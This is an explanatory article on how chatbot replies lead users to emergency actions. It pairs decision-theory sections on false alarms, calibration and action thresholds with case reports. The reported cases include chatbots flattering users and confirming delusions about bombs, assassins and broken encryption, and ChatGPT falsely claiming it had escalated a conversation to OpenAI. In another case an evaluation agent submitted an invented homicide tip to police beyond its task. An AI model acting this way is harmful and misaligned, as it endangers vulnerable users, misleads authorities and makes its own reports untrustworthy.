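# Chatbot statements that lead users to take emergency action

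## How a chatbot's statement can lead to an emergency action

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are computer programs that answer questions in ordinary language. People ask them questions such as whether a chest pain is a heart attack or a noise downstairs is a burglar, and some act on the answer immediately by calling the police, leaving the house, going to hospital or picking up a weapon. An emergency action here means any drastic or urgent step that a person takes because they believe there is danger.

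A chatbot's wrong answer can lead a user to seek emergency help needlessly or discourage them from seeking help they need. A man on a train to Tokyo Station came to think his backpack held a bomb. He told the BBC, in an account republished by Hiru News, that ChatGPT confirmed his suspicion and directed him to the police, who checked the bag and found nothing. WWAYTV3's *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports that the man alleges the chatbot's advice discouraged him from seeking treatment before a life-threatening pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung.

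A chatbot's statement about danger can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm warns of danger when there is none, and a false reassurance denies danger or urgency when it exists. Counting correct warnings and correct reassurances, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The danger is real | There is no danger |
|---|---|---|
| **The chatbot states that there is danger** | True alarm: the user has reason to act and may act in time | False alarm: the user may act for nothing, or do harm by acting |
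| **The chatbot states that there is no danger, or no hurry** | False reassurance: the user may wait while the harm grows | True reassurance: the user stays put and loses nothing |

The table classifies statements and does not show what happens to the user. People sometimes ignore true alarms, and many false ones do no harm because the reader dismisses them. One reply can also belong to two categories. If a man in a psychiatric crisis asks about a nonexistent bomb in a bag, a reply that confirms the bomb and ignores his mental state is both a false alarm about the bag and a false reassurance about him.

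The four outcomes also differ in how likely they are to become known. A false alarm comes to light when the police open the bag, and a false reassurance when the patient reaches intensive care. A true reassurance leaves no trace, because the person went to bed and woke up well. News reports and court filings can therefore show how an error happens but not how often, because nobody has counted the conversations that ended uneventfully.

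### From the user's report to the user's action

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has had a headache all evening and that her husband now has one too. One possible cause is carbon monoxide, an odorless, colorless gas that a faulty boiler can give off and that can kill people in their sleep. There are five steps between her message and any action she takes, and an error can occur at each one.

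The process starts with what a user chooses to tell the chatbot. She may leave out that the boiler is twenty years old, or that she and her husband shared a bottle of wine, because neither fact seems relevant to her. The chatbot then draws on the text of the conversation, general patterns it learned in training, and search results if the product includes a search tool. Its statement may be firmer or softer than that material warrants. After reading it, she may take "possibly" to mean "yes" or "no". What she does next depends on what she believes, but also on the hour, the weather, the cost of a callout and whether her husband thinks she is fussing.

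A chatbot usually cannot observe the scene it describes. It cannot test the air in the user's kitchen, take a pulse, look out of a window or open a backpack. A photograph helps, but it shows only what the user chose to photograph. Search results help with public dangers, such as a storm warning or a boiler recall, but hardly ever with private ones, because no web page records whether there is a stranger in the user's garden tonight. So when a chatbot writes "there is carbon monoxide in your house", the sentence reads like an observation but is based only on the user's message and general knowledge about headaches and boilers.

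The user can easily mistake such a reply for a second opinion. How much it should change her estimate of the danger depends on how differently the chatbot answers when the danger is real and when it is not. Suppose the base rate is one in 1,000, meaning that one in 1,000 people who voice a certain fear are in real danger. If the chatbot confirms the fear in 90% of the real cases and also in 90% of the unreal ones, its confirmation doesn't change the chance of danger, which is still one in 1,000. If it confirms 90% of the real cases and only 9% of the unreal ones, a confirmation is ten times as likely when the danger is real, and the chance rises to about one in 100. Even then, about 99 of every 100 people whose fear is confirmed are not in danger. However sure it sounds, a chatbot that mostly agrees with whatever its user suspects is close to the first case, and its confirmation is little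 evidence of danger.

### Calibration

A chatbot is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its statements prove true. If it makes 100 statements with 70% confidence and about 70 prove true, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 50 prove true, it is overconfident, and a user who relies on the 70% figure will act too readily when told that danger is likely and too seldom when told that safety is likely. If 90 prove true, the chatbot is underconfident, and the effects are reversed.

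A chatbot can be well calibrated and still be useless. Suppose 1,000 people write in about the same symptom, and 50 of them have a real emergency. A chatbot that answers "5%" to everyone is perfectly calibrated, but it tells nobody anything about their own case. A better chatbot asks a few questions, then answers "41%" to 100 people and "1%" to the other 900. If 41 of the 100 and 9 of the 900 have the emergency, this chatbot is also perfectly calibrated, and it distinguishes people who are probably fine from people who may well not be. A chatbot needs calibration to avoid giving misleading numbers, but it also needs the separate skill of telling cases apart.

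### Probability, wording and recommended action

A reply about danger contains up to three things: a probability, given as a figure or implied; the wording, including how blunt it is and whether it has a hedge; and a recommended action. A hedge is a phrase, such as "possibly" or "I cannot verify this", that marks a statement as uncertain. Each of the three could in principle change with what is at stake.

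A chatbot's statement about how likely a danger is does not determine what it recommends. Suppose the right probability of carbon monoxide in the couple's house is 2%. The chatbot could truthfully say "this is unlikely to be carbon monoxide" or "this could be carbon monoxide", and after either statement it could recommend an early night, or recommend that they get outside now and call the gas emergency line from the street. A 2% chance of a lethal gas in the bedroom is an excellent reason to stand in the cold for half an hour, even though the same chance of rain is no reason to carry an umbrella.

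Failing to separate the probability, the wording and the recommended action can lead to opposite mistakes. A chatbot trying to get the couple out of the house may overstate the probability ("you are being poisoned"), which is a false alarm 98 times in 100 even though the advice is sound. Or it may report the probability accurately, as "probably nothing", but weaken its recommendation to match, so the couple go to bed in a house that might kill them. Almost everyone accepts that the recommended action should depend on the stakes. People disagree about whether the wording should, and especially about whether the probability should.

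### The action threshold

In the simplest case, standard decision theory can be used to calculate how probable a danger must be before acting is better than waiting.

Let C be the cost of acting: the taxi, the lost evening, the hours in a waiting room. Let L be the loss if the danger is real and nobody acts. Assume for now that acting averts the whole of that loss, and write p for the probability that the danger is real. A person who acts pays C whether or not there was any danger. A person who waits pays L with probability p and nothing otherwise, so that waiting costs pL on average. Acting is the cheaper choice when

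C < pL, which is the same as p > C/L.

The ratio C/L is the action threshold. C and L can be in any unit, as long as both use the same one. If C = 1 and L = 1,000, the threshold is 1/1,000, or 0.1%. At a probability of 0.5%, the expected loss is 5 from waiting and 1 from acting, so the person should go. At 0.05%, the expected loss is 0.5 from waiting and still 1 from acting, so the person should stay at home.

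With a threshold this low, correct advice can send many people to hospital needlessly. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 0.1% chance of being in danger, and losing a life is 1,000 times as bad as losing an evening to a hospital trip. If they all go, 999 can be expected to make the trip for nothing, but the one life saved makes up for the lost evenings. Telling each of them "you are in danger" would be false in 999 cases. The chatbot can send the same people with a message that is true for all of them, such as "this is very unlikely, but it is easy to rule out and deadly to miss, so go".

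The simple formula assumes that acting averts the whole loss. If acting averts only a fraction r, a person who acts still loses (1 − r)L when the danger is real, and the threshold rises to C/(rL). With r at one half, the 0.1% above becomes 0.2%. C may also be large. For someone who goes outside with a hammer to meet an imagined intruder, C includes the chance of hitting a neighbor. If that puts C at 100 while L stays at 1,000, the threshold is 10%, and if C exceeds L, no probability is high enough to justify acting. Part of C often falls on other people, as when officers answer one call and reach another late, and a user who counts only her own trouble will set the threshold too low. A chatbot also usually lacks the information to determine C or L for a particular user. A night in an emergency department, for example, may be a nuisance to someone who can easily afford it but cost another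 person the equivalent of a month's rent.

Finding out more is often an alternative to acting or waiting. The woman with the headache may have a carbon monoxide detector on the wall. She can answer a question about it in a few seconds, and asking is almost the only way a chatbot can get better evidence about a room it cannot see.

How useful it is for a chatbot to tell cases apart also depends on the threshold. In the calibration example, one chatbot gave everyone 5%, while another gave some people 41% and the rest 1%. With a threshold of 10%, the second chatbot is much more useful because it identifies 100 people who should act, while the first identifies none. If the threshold is 0.1%, it doesn't matter which one a person asks, because every figure either chatbot gives is above the threshold and everyone should act.

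Low thresholds also make calibration hard to check. At a threshold of 0.1%, advice to stay at home is right only if the chance of danger is below one in 1,000. Even if the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no emergencies among 1,000 users. A tester would need about 3,000 conversations without an emergency to be 95% confident that the rate is lower. A chatbot can therefore pass a test of a few hundred cases with no misses and still reassure users whose risk is above the threshold.

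### Systems that contact the authorities themselves

In each case so far, a person reads the statement and decides what to do. But some AI systems can now browse websites and fill in forms, so a statement can reach the authorities without anyone reviewing it first. On July 18, 2026, at 11:27 p.m., Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It used PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, which the department set up to gather information on such cases, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the message, which began "I may have information regarding this case" and continued "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". The model had seen nobody, so the second claim was false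 even though the message opened with a hedge.

The model was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and no user had asked for a tip. Anthropic's instructions, which ABC News also quotes, barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended behavior. Anthropic does not name the organizations involved and judges that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

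The police agree that the harm was limited but are much more concerned about the incident. The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators. Officials have not explained why it was marked as spam, so it is hard to say whether a similar tip would be too. Anthropic discovered the incident on September 28, ten weeks after it happened. It notified the department on October 7, according to the police statement; Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, gives October 8. The department called the delay unacceptable. In a passage Landymore quotes, it added that its own vetting of tips had limited the damage, but that it was still serious for an AI system to present invented information as coming from someone who knew about a killing.

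A conversation with a chatbot can also lead to a police visit when the company reports an alarming statement made by the user rather than the chatbot. 김 (2026), in *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?*, describes a South Korean man who disliked Claude's answers and typed, on November 24, 2026, that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic passed the message and his user information to the FBI, which asked the Korean police for help. Officers went to his apartment on December 2 with a special operations unit standing by, found no explosives, and closed the matter on the spot.

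## Cases in which a chatbot confirmed a threat and the user acted

Four men took emergency action after long conversations with chatbots that, according to the men or their families, had confirmed or invented a threat. The supposed threats were a bomb, a team of assassins, a coming collapse of computer security and a war over a captive AI, none of which was real. The evidence is much better for some cases than for others. A former OpenAI researcher has read the transcripts of one man's conversation, while the public knows about another man's mainly from a lawsuit.

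### Taka: a bomb in a backpack

*"Went Outside at Dawn Armed, Threatened Wife"... Cases of 'AI-Induced Delusions' Spreading*, The Asia Business Daily's summary of a BBC investigation, describes a neurologist whom the BBC calls Taka. He began using ChatGPT in April 2025 to discuss his work, and the chatbot praised him as a "revolutionary thinker". Later he came to believe that he could read people's minds, and one day he became convinced that he was carrying a bomb to Tokyo Station in his backpack.

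Taka says ChatGPT agreed that there was a bomb in his backpack. He doesn't mention it giving any evidence, and it had no information about the backpack beyond what he had typed. He says that when he arrived at Tokyo Station, it told him to get rid of the bomb in a toilet, and he left the bag there. He then went to the police, again on ChatGPT's advice. They searched the bag and found nothing.

Telling the police is sound advice for anyone who believes he is carrying a bomb. If the bomb is real, officers can clear the area. If it isn't, they will see that he is unwell and may be able to get him help. But ChatGPT could have given this advice without agreeing that there was a bomb. It could have written "I can't see inside your bag, so step away from it and tell the station staff now", which would have sent Taka to the same officers without strengthening his belief. It could also have asked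 who packed the bag and whether anyone else had touched it. If a man packed his own bag that morning and suddenly becomes convinced that it holds a bomb, he is far more likely to be ill than to be right.

The advice to leave the bag in the toilet is harder to defend. If the bomb had been real, leaving it in an enclosed room in a crowded station would have put strangers in danger. Even without a bomb, an abandoned bag could have started a panic.

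Taka's delusions continued after the police search. He stopped using ChatGPT once he began to feel that it was controlling his mind, but his delusions got worse, and he tried to assault and sexually assault his wife. She escaped and called the police, who arrested him, and he spent two months in hospital. His wife says that ChatGPT had taken over his personality. His deterioration after he stopped using it suggests that his illness no longer depended on the chatbot by then. It is unclear how far the chatbot caused the illness in the first place.

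The account rests on what Taka and his wife told the BBC and on chat logs that he shared. The logs do not cover the train journey, so nobody else can check the exchange about the bomb. How much ChatGPT was at fault depends on its exact wording. It raised a false alarm if it wrote "There is a bomb in your bag", but not if it wrote "If you think there is a bomb in your bag, leave it and find a police officer". A man in a psychotic state could easily remember the second sentence as the first. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that it trains its models to support users, but the statement that The Asia Business Daily quotes does not address what ChatGPT said about the bag.

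### Adam Hourican: assassins in a van

Adam Hourican, a retired civil servant in Northern Ireland, downloaded Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, out of curiosity. After his cat died in August 2025, he started spending up to five hours a day talking to Ani, an animated character in the app, according to PC Gamer's *A Grok chatbot convinced someone it had become sentient*. He lived alone and found Ani kind.

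After a few days, Ani claimed to have feelings and said that Hourican could help it become fully conscious. It told him that xAI was watching them both for this reason. Later it claimed that it had reached full consciousness and could cure cancer. Hourican had already told it that both of his parents had died of cancer. Late one night in mid-August, Ani told him that xAI had sent people to kill him and shut it down.

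Some of the details Ani gave were true. It named xAI staff who it said had discussed Hourican in meetings, and he searched online and found that the names belonged to real employees. It also named a company that xAI had supposedly hired to watch him, which was a real firm in Northern Ireland. Hourican took these matches as evidence that the rest of the story was true.

Finding that the named employees were real gave Hourican almost no evidence of a plot. A language model can get real employees' names from its training text or a web search and use them as easily in a made-up story as in a true one, so Hourican would have found real people whether or not there was a plot.

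To test the story, he needed a check that would probably fail if Ani had made it up. For example, he could have asked Ani which lights were on in his house, since a chatbot would have to guess what somebody watching from the street could see.

Hourican also supplied some of the evidence himself. When a drone flew near his house, he told Ani, which said that the surveillance firm was flying it. He was then locked out of his phone for reasons he couldn't work out, and he says that this fueled everything that followed. Tangermann's *Grok Convinces Man to Arm Himself* quotes a message in which Ani gave the drone's call sign as "red fang", its altitude as 3,000 feet and its last position as 300 yards west of the house. Nothing suggests that Ani could track a drone. The precise figures made the story less likely to be true, because more details had to be right, but they made it sound like inside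 information. Ani also said that it was not supposed to reveal any of this, which gave Hourican a reason not to expect confirmation from anyone else.

A chatbot told one user, "I'm telling you, they will kill you if you don't act now." At 3 a.m. he was sitting at his kitchen table with a knife and a hammer, waiting for a van. He played music to get himself ready for a fight, then took the hammer outside and found the street empty.

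Hourican later told the BBC that if a van had happened to be parked there, he would have smashed its front window. Because of that risk to strangers, he would have needed very strong evidence of a threat to justify going out armed. Staying behind a locked door and calling the police would have been safer for everyone, including Hourican if the assassins had been real. By telling him to act at once, Ani also discouraged him from finding out more first.

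The empty street showed that Ani's prediction was wrong, but Hourican escaped the delusion by reading about other people who had been through something similar. His story is based on his interview with the BBC and the messages it quotes. Retellings differ on small points, such as whether the conversations lasted two weeks or several and whether he also took the knife outside. xAI did not respond to the BBC. Luke Nicholls, a social psychologist who has tested several chatbots in simulated conversations, told the BBC that Grok is more prone than others to start role-playing and can say frightening things in its first message.

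### Allan Brooks: a warning to three agencies

Allan Brooks, an entrepreneur in Ontario, Canada, had used ChatGPT since 2023 to draft emails and help with his work, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), which he filed against OpenAI in a California court. The New York Times, which first reported his story, wrote that the trouble began with a simple question about pi in 2025. When the conversation moved on to his own ideas about numbers, ChatGPT told him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. It then affirmed that the discovery could break the encryption that protects banks and other essential systems.

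Brooks was suspicious and kept asking ChatGPT whether this was real. ChatGPT reassured him more than fifty times that it was, according to a review of delusions linked to chatbots by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues. One of his questions began "You're not just hyping me up, right".

ChatGPT confirmed Brooks's theory fifty times, but the fiftieth confirmation added almost no evidence that the theory was true. Brooks was putting the same question to the same program, and each new answer drew on a conversation that already contained the earlier ones. Once ChatGPT had agreed a few times, it could be expected to keep agreeing whether or not the mathematics was any good. Separate confirmations from fifty mathematicians would have been strong evidence. Even if each mathematician were only twice as likely to approve of a true theory as of a false one, ten independent approvals would multiply the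 odds in its favor by 1,024.

He still sent warnings to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and the US National Security Agency. Given what he believed, this was reasonable, because even a small chance of a disaster on that scale justifies sending an email. The problem was that ChatGPT had persuaded him to take a baseless danger seriously. He also spent weeks on the supposed discovery and suffered what he describes in his lawsuit as a severe mental health crisis.

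Brooks escaped the delusion by describing his discovery to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was real at close to zero. Gemini had not been involved in the previous weeks of conversation, so its assessment was more independent than ChatGPT's was by then.

Steven Adler, who used to lead safety research projects at OpenAI, later obtained the transcripts from Brooks and analyzed more than a million words covering about a month. He found that ChatGPT kept misleading Brooks after his delusion ended. Brooks wanted it to report its own behavior to OpenAI, and it answered that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI" (quoted from Adler's analysis in Fortune, 2025). It also said that the conversation would be logged and taken seriously, and repeatedly mentioned "multiple critical flags". Futurism reports that when Brooks wrote "Prove to me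 you're self reporting", ChatGPT gave him further assurances.

None of this was true, because ChatGPT had no means of sending such a report. This false reassurance gives a user less reason to contact the company himself, since he believes its staff are already looking at his case. A chatbot could do great harm if it falsely told somebody with chest pain that it had called an ambulance. Brooks could hardly have spotted the falsehood from the conversation alone. Wilkins reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that even Adler began to doubt his own expertise as he read the logs.

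The transcripts make this the best documented of the four cases. They show what ChatGPT wrote, but not how Brooks would have fared with a different chatbot or with none. In his lawsuit, Brooks blames the design of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Tech Justice Law Project, which backs the suit, alleges that the model was built to mirror users' emotions and prolong their engagement, and that ChatGPT's tone changed after Brooks had used earlier versions for months without trouble. The case is now part of a coordinated proceeding in the California state courts.

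### Jonathan Gavalas: an armed trip to an airport

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, killed himself on October 2, 2025, after about two months of conversations with Gemini. His father, Joel Gavalas, sued Google for wrongful death and product liability on March 4, 2026 (O'Brien, 2026). Nearly everything publicly known about the conversations comes from this lawsuit.

According to the complaint, Gavalas first used Gemini for everyday tasks like shopping, writing and planning trips. Gemini allegedly later told him that it was a conscious superintelligence, that they were in love, and that he had been chosen to lead a war to free it from "digital captivity". ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt* adds that Gemini allegedly convinced him that he was under federal investigation and that his father was a "foreign intelligence asset".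 If so, it gave him a reason to distrust one of the people most likely to talk him out of the delusion.

Gemini allegedly supported this with operational details and claims to have access to government systems. Court Watch reports that Gemini gave Gavalas the coordinates of a cargo hub at Miami International Airport, a description of a truck, and information about a "kill box" on the truck that held a humanlike robot, newly arrived on a secret flight from Britain. The cargo hub exists, as do the xAI employees, but that is not evidence that a robot was passing through it. The supposed access to government systems was more dangerous because it offered an explanation of how a chatbot could know about a secret flight, and Gavalas could not check it.

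He went to the cargo hub with knives and tactical gear. According to the complaint, the plan was to intercept the truck and stage a "catastrophic accident" that would destroy it and kill the driver and any witnesses. No such truck came, but trucks are common at cargo hubs, and one that roughly matched the description could have arrived by chance.

When Gavalas told Gemini that the truck wasn't there, it allegedly responded with a new warning about a government department instead of telling him that the story was made up. The truck's absence could have exposed the delusion, but the new warning could make that absence seem like confirmation that powerful enemies were at work. Nothing corrected Gavalas's beliefs before he died. His father alleges that Gemini urged his son to take his own life after the mission failed.

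In Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*, Google responds that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. The company also says it designs Gemini not to encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm. Both sides could be right about what the conversations contain, because a chatbot can give a hotline number in one message and return to the story in the next. How much the referrals could have helped depends largely on whether they came before the airport trip and what Gemini wrote right after them. No court appears to have ruled on the father's claims. The better-known rulings on chatbots and suicide come from a case over Character.AI, a different product, and do not address the facts alleged here.

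### A Danish student and the stock market

A similar case in Denmark has stronger medical evidence. A man in his twenties who was finishing his master's thesis uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement that could predict the stock market and so protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT kept affirming the idea. Convinced that something major was about to happen in the markets, he spent two days wandering the grounds of the national parliament until the security service asked him to leave. He then contacted several prominent politicians to offer his help, and his family took him to a psychiatric emergency department.

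He kept using ChatGPT in the hospital, and it kept confirming his beliefs. He had mentioned the chatbot when he arrived, but the staff did not ask more about it. His psychiatrist learned how large a part the chatbot had played only after reading the full log months later, and then settled on a diagnosis of a single manic episode with psychotic symptoms. Seven months after his discharge, he had no symptoms and was working full time.

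The psychiatrist and the patient both think that ChatGPT contributed to the illness. They may well be right, but nobody can know what would have happened without ChatGPT. The patient was also under heavy strain, with his thesis to finish and serious illness in his family.

### What the cases have in common

The men in all five cases started by asking about work, mathematics, shopping or a diary, or just wanted company. The supposed emergency arose days or weeks later. By then each had reasons to trust the chatbot, which had been useful or kind to him and, in most of the cases, had told him that he was exceptional. When the warning came, the men had already accepted much of what led up to it, whereas a stranger would have laughed at it.

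Nicholls suggested to the BBC that this can happen when a user thinks he is having a serious conversation about reality but the chatbot has begun to treat his life like the plot of a novel. This explanation fits the cases of Hourican and Gavalas best. Villains, secret informants and races against time are normal in a thriller, and a program that continues the story well will produce more of them. Brooks's case looks more like sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, which researchers have also measured in experiments and in large collections of chat logs. The distinction matters for prevention. A less sycophantic chatbot would have told Brooks that his mathematics was wrong, but in Hourican's case Ani introduced the assassins itself, so he had raised no suspicion for it to reject.

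Gemini helped Brooks out of his delusion within a single exchange but, if the complaint is right, drew Gavalas deeper into his over two months. The cases therefore don't show that one company's chatbot is safe and another's is dangerous. The two men may have used different versions of Gemini, but the most obvious difference is that Brooks asked his question in a new conversation.

Failed predictions did little to help users. Taka got worse even though the bag held no bomb, and Gavalas allegedly received a new explanation after the truck never came. Hourican and Brooks recovered with help from accounts by other people and a second chatbot, which had played no part in forming their beliefs.

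Some of these similarities, however, may reflect which cases reach the press and the courts. A man who asks a chatbot about a noise, gets a false alarm, calls the police and learns that it was a fox is unlikely to make the news. Short false alarms like this could be far more common than long delusional spirals and still be almost absent from the record.

Reports also stress that Taka, Hourican, Brooks and the Danish student had no history of psychosis or serious mental illness. This makes it less likely that the chatbots only aggravated a known condition, but it does not show that they caused a new one, since nobody has a history of psychosis before their first episode.

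### How common such cases are

The Human Line Project, a support group for people psychologically harmed by conversations with chatbots, has the largest public collection of cases. Etienne Brisson, a Canadian, started the collection, and Brooks helped found the group. By the spring of 2026, the group had collected 414 cases from 31 countries, according to The Asia Business Daily. Some of the 14 people whose delusions the BBC investigated are members.

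If the reports are genuine and do not overlap, at least 414 people in more than one country have been affected. The figure is weaker evidence about emergency actions, because it covers several kinds of psychological harm, and many of those people may never have called the police, armed themselves or gone anywhere in response.

The count also doesn't measure frequency, because it includes only people who have found the group. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a man named James still believed he had to rescue his chatbot when he came across the New York Times article about Brooks, which mentioned the group. Pulitzer Center describes another man, Jim, who recovered from a crisis involving Grok and then saw an article about Brisson while scrolling through the news. The Danish student contacted a journalist after reading that the newspaper had looked for Danish cases and found none. The count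 may rise because more people are falling ill or because more of them are reading about such cases. Those who died before joining are missing from the count, and people who are still deluded have little reason to join.

ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, a figure that Santa Clara University cites. Dividing that by the 414 cases gives one case per 1.9 million users, but this rate means very little because nobody knows what share of affected people contact the group. The true number of cases would be about 4,000 if one in ten does, and about 400,000 if one in 1,000 does.

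Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* uses a reader survey instead. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, asked his readers whether people close to them had become psychotic through using a chatbot. He estimated that this happens each year to between one person in 100,000, on a strict definition, and one in 10,000, on a loose one. Among 800 million people, that would be 8,000 to 80,000 cases a year, roughly 20 to 200 times the group's entire count. The estimate could easily be far off, because his readers are not typical of the public and most of them were judging someone else's mental health. But the survey avoids the group's main weakness, because the affected person did not have to come forward.

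OpenAI, which can count from the conversations themselves, reported in October 2025 that about 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 out of 800 million. This figure has the opposite problem from the support group's, because it includes people whose illness had nothing to do with the chatbot. If psychosis begins in 20 of every 100,000 people a year, 160,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users would develop it in a year even if the chatbot had no effect.

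To find out how often chatbots cause such crises, researchers would have to compare chatbot users with similar people who do not use chatbots, or users of a more sycophantic model with users of a less sycophantic one. The companies hold most of the data for these comparisons, and Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, has warned that they will be more inclined to publish findings that reflect well on them. To find out how often the crises lead to emergency action, researchers would also need to know what users did after closing the app, which the logs seldom record.

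## Cases in medical emergencies and natural disasters

Most people who ask a chatbot about a possible emergency are responding to a real symptom or event, such as an earthquake, rather than a delusion. *Behavioral Dynamics of AI Trust and Health Care Delays Among Adults* reports a survey in which 1,525 of 2,460 people had used AI for health advice, whereas OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in only 0.07% of its weekly users. Chatbots can still mislead clear-headed people, and in the best-known medical cases they gave false reassurance rather than false alarms like those about bombs and assassins.

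### Scott Winters: five weeks in a recliner

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor from Florida, alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before he had a pulmonary embolism. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) says that he fell ill in 2022 and that doctors largely dismissed his symptoms before he was diagnosed with a bowel condition and chronic prostatitis in 2024. When he first asked ChatGPT about his health, it advised him to consult a healthcare provider. According to the complaint, ChatGPT gave this advice less often the more he used it, and began to offer its own treatment plans.

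In June 2025 he started having dizzy spells, and on June 8 one forced him to stop in the middle of a sermon. Paramedics examined him and said he appeared stable. ChatGPT allegedly told him to take it easy, and then attributed the dizziness to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that regulate functions such as heart rate and blood pressure. It approved of his resting in a recliner and said he was already doing "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend". On June 10 he was too dizzy to stand and had to crawl to the bathroom. He sent ChatGPT a photograph of the floor between him and his chair, and it explained how to scoot back.

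Winters wrote that people in his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital. ChatGPT allegedly called his choice "incredibly brave" and "physiologically sound". About two weeks before the embolism, it told him he was "nowhere near the count or depth" of episodes that would leave him bedbound, and suggested his condition would become serious only after eight to ten more. In the last hours, he mentioned tenderness in his groin. ChatGPT replied that this was "very likely another minor piece of the long story" of his gut and pelvic trouble and "not something dangerous".

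On the morning of July 13, he had severe chest pain and shortness of breath and called 911. The hospital found massive clots in both lungs. He survived, but for weeks he needed his family's help to stand, walk and eat.

The reply about his groin is the clearest error, if the complaint quotes it fairly. Sitting still for weeks raises the risk of a blood clot in the leg, and tenderness in the groin can be a sign of one. Both the sitting and the tenderness were apparent from his conversations with ChatGPT. A missed clot can do far more harm than an unnecessary scan, so even a small chance of a clot was reason to get checked. ChatGPT could still have called the old trouble the more likely cause and added, "you have hardly moved for five weeks, so have a doctor check for a clot today".

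It is harder to say how far ChatGPT caused the embolism. According to the complaint, his doctors blamed his lack of movement, but they also thought a series of smaller embolisms might have caused the earlier dizziness. If lack of movement caused the clots, the advice to rest helped make him ill. If he already had small clots on June 8, ChatGPT did not cause them, but its diagnosis gave him a reason not to get tests that might have found them. The paramedics would also have missed those clots, but they saw him only once, while he described his symptoms to ChatGPT for another five weeks. Both explanations could be true, since rest could have made an existing problem worse.

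This is the plaintiff's version, and the complaint quotes only some of several hundred messages. Even the quoted messages mention doctors a few times, and one suggests discussing Parkinson's disease with a neurologist. The hospital notes are stronger evidence on the diagnosis. One doctor wrote, "I do not believe he has any dysautonomia (self-diagnosed from the internet)". But the notes aren't independent evidence of what ChatGPT told Winters, because the staff learned about that from him.

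Winters sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on July 22, 2026, seeking damages and a court order requiring safeguards for other users. Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care* lists eight causes of action, including negligence and violations of California's consumer protection and privacy laws. According to CBS News, OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals. This may help the company against the claim that it practiced medicine without a license, but it doesn't address whether ChatGPT's replies were wrong. No court appears to have ruled on the claims.

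Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a suit by the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering her off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive.

### A delayed diagnosis in Switzerland

The clinical case report *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) is stronger evidence than a lawsuit because the doctors who wrote it had no legal claim to win and printed part of the chat log. It describes a 63-year-old man who began to see double after a catheter procedure for an irregular heartbeat. The specialist who had treated him called this a harmless after-effect but told him to see a general practitioner or go to the emergency department if it happened again.

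The man then had a second episode. He was already wondering about a stroke, and he hoped ChatGPT would give him a milder explanation and save him the trip. He asked whether visual disturbance was possible after the procedure. ChatGPT said it was, added that most cases clear up on their own, and told him to inform his physician. He stayed at home. About 24 hours later he had a third episode and called an ambulance. Doctors diagnosed a transient ischemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain that can precede a full stroke. He went home after two days with no lasting damage.

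Saenger and colleagues then asked ChatGPT, "I have visual disturbances after catheter ablation. Could this be a stroke?" This time the answer included "Do not delay seeking medical care". The patient had asked about side effects in general, without saying that he was seeing double or feared a stroke, and received a roughly fair answer. A chatbot could have learned both facts by asking "Is this happening to you now?"

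The report's title blames ChatGPT for the delay, which seems too strong. The specialist had already called the symptoms harmless, and the patient ignored his advice to get help if they returned. The patient was looking for an excuse, and ChatGPT gave him one. He was using GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date, and newer models may well ask more questions. But a frightened patient can still phrase a question in a way that invites a comforting answer.

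### A heart attack caught in time

Chatbots also give correct warnings of emergencies. *Overcoming Normalcy Bias in Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Ikeda, Oyamada and Hayashi, 2026) reports the case of a Japanese man in his early sixties who felt discomfort in his chest and neck at about 11:40 one morning in August 2025. He also had a toothache and a cold sweat. He thought the cause was a dental problem or tiredness. His pulse and blood pressure didn't look alarming to him, and the nearby heart clinics were closed that day.

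At about 11:45 a man typed his symptoms into a chatbot, which told him to contact emergency medical services immediately. He asked twice more and got the same instruction. At 11:51 he asked his family to call an ambulance, and he reached the hospital at 12:16. One of the arteries supplying his heart was 99% blocked. Doctors had reopened it by 13:35, less than two hours after the first symptoms, and he recovered well.

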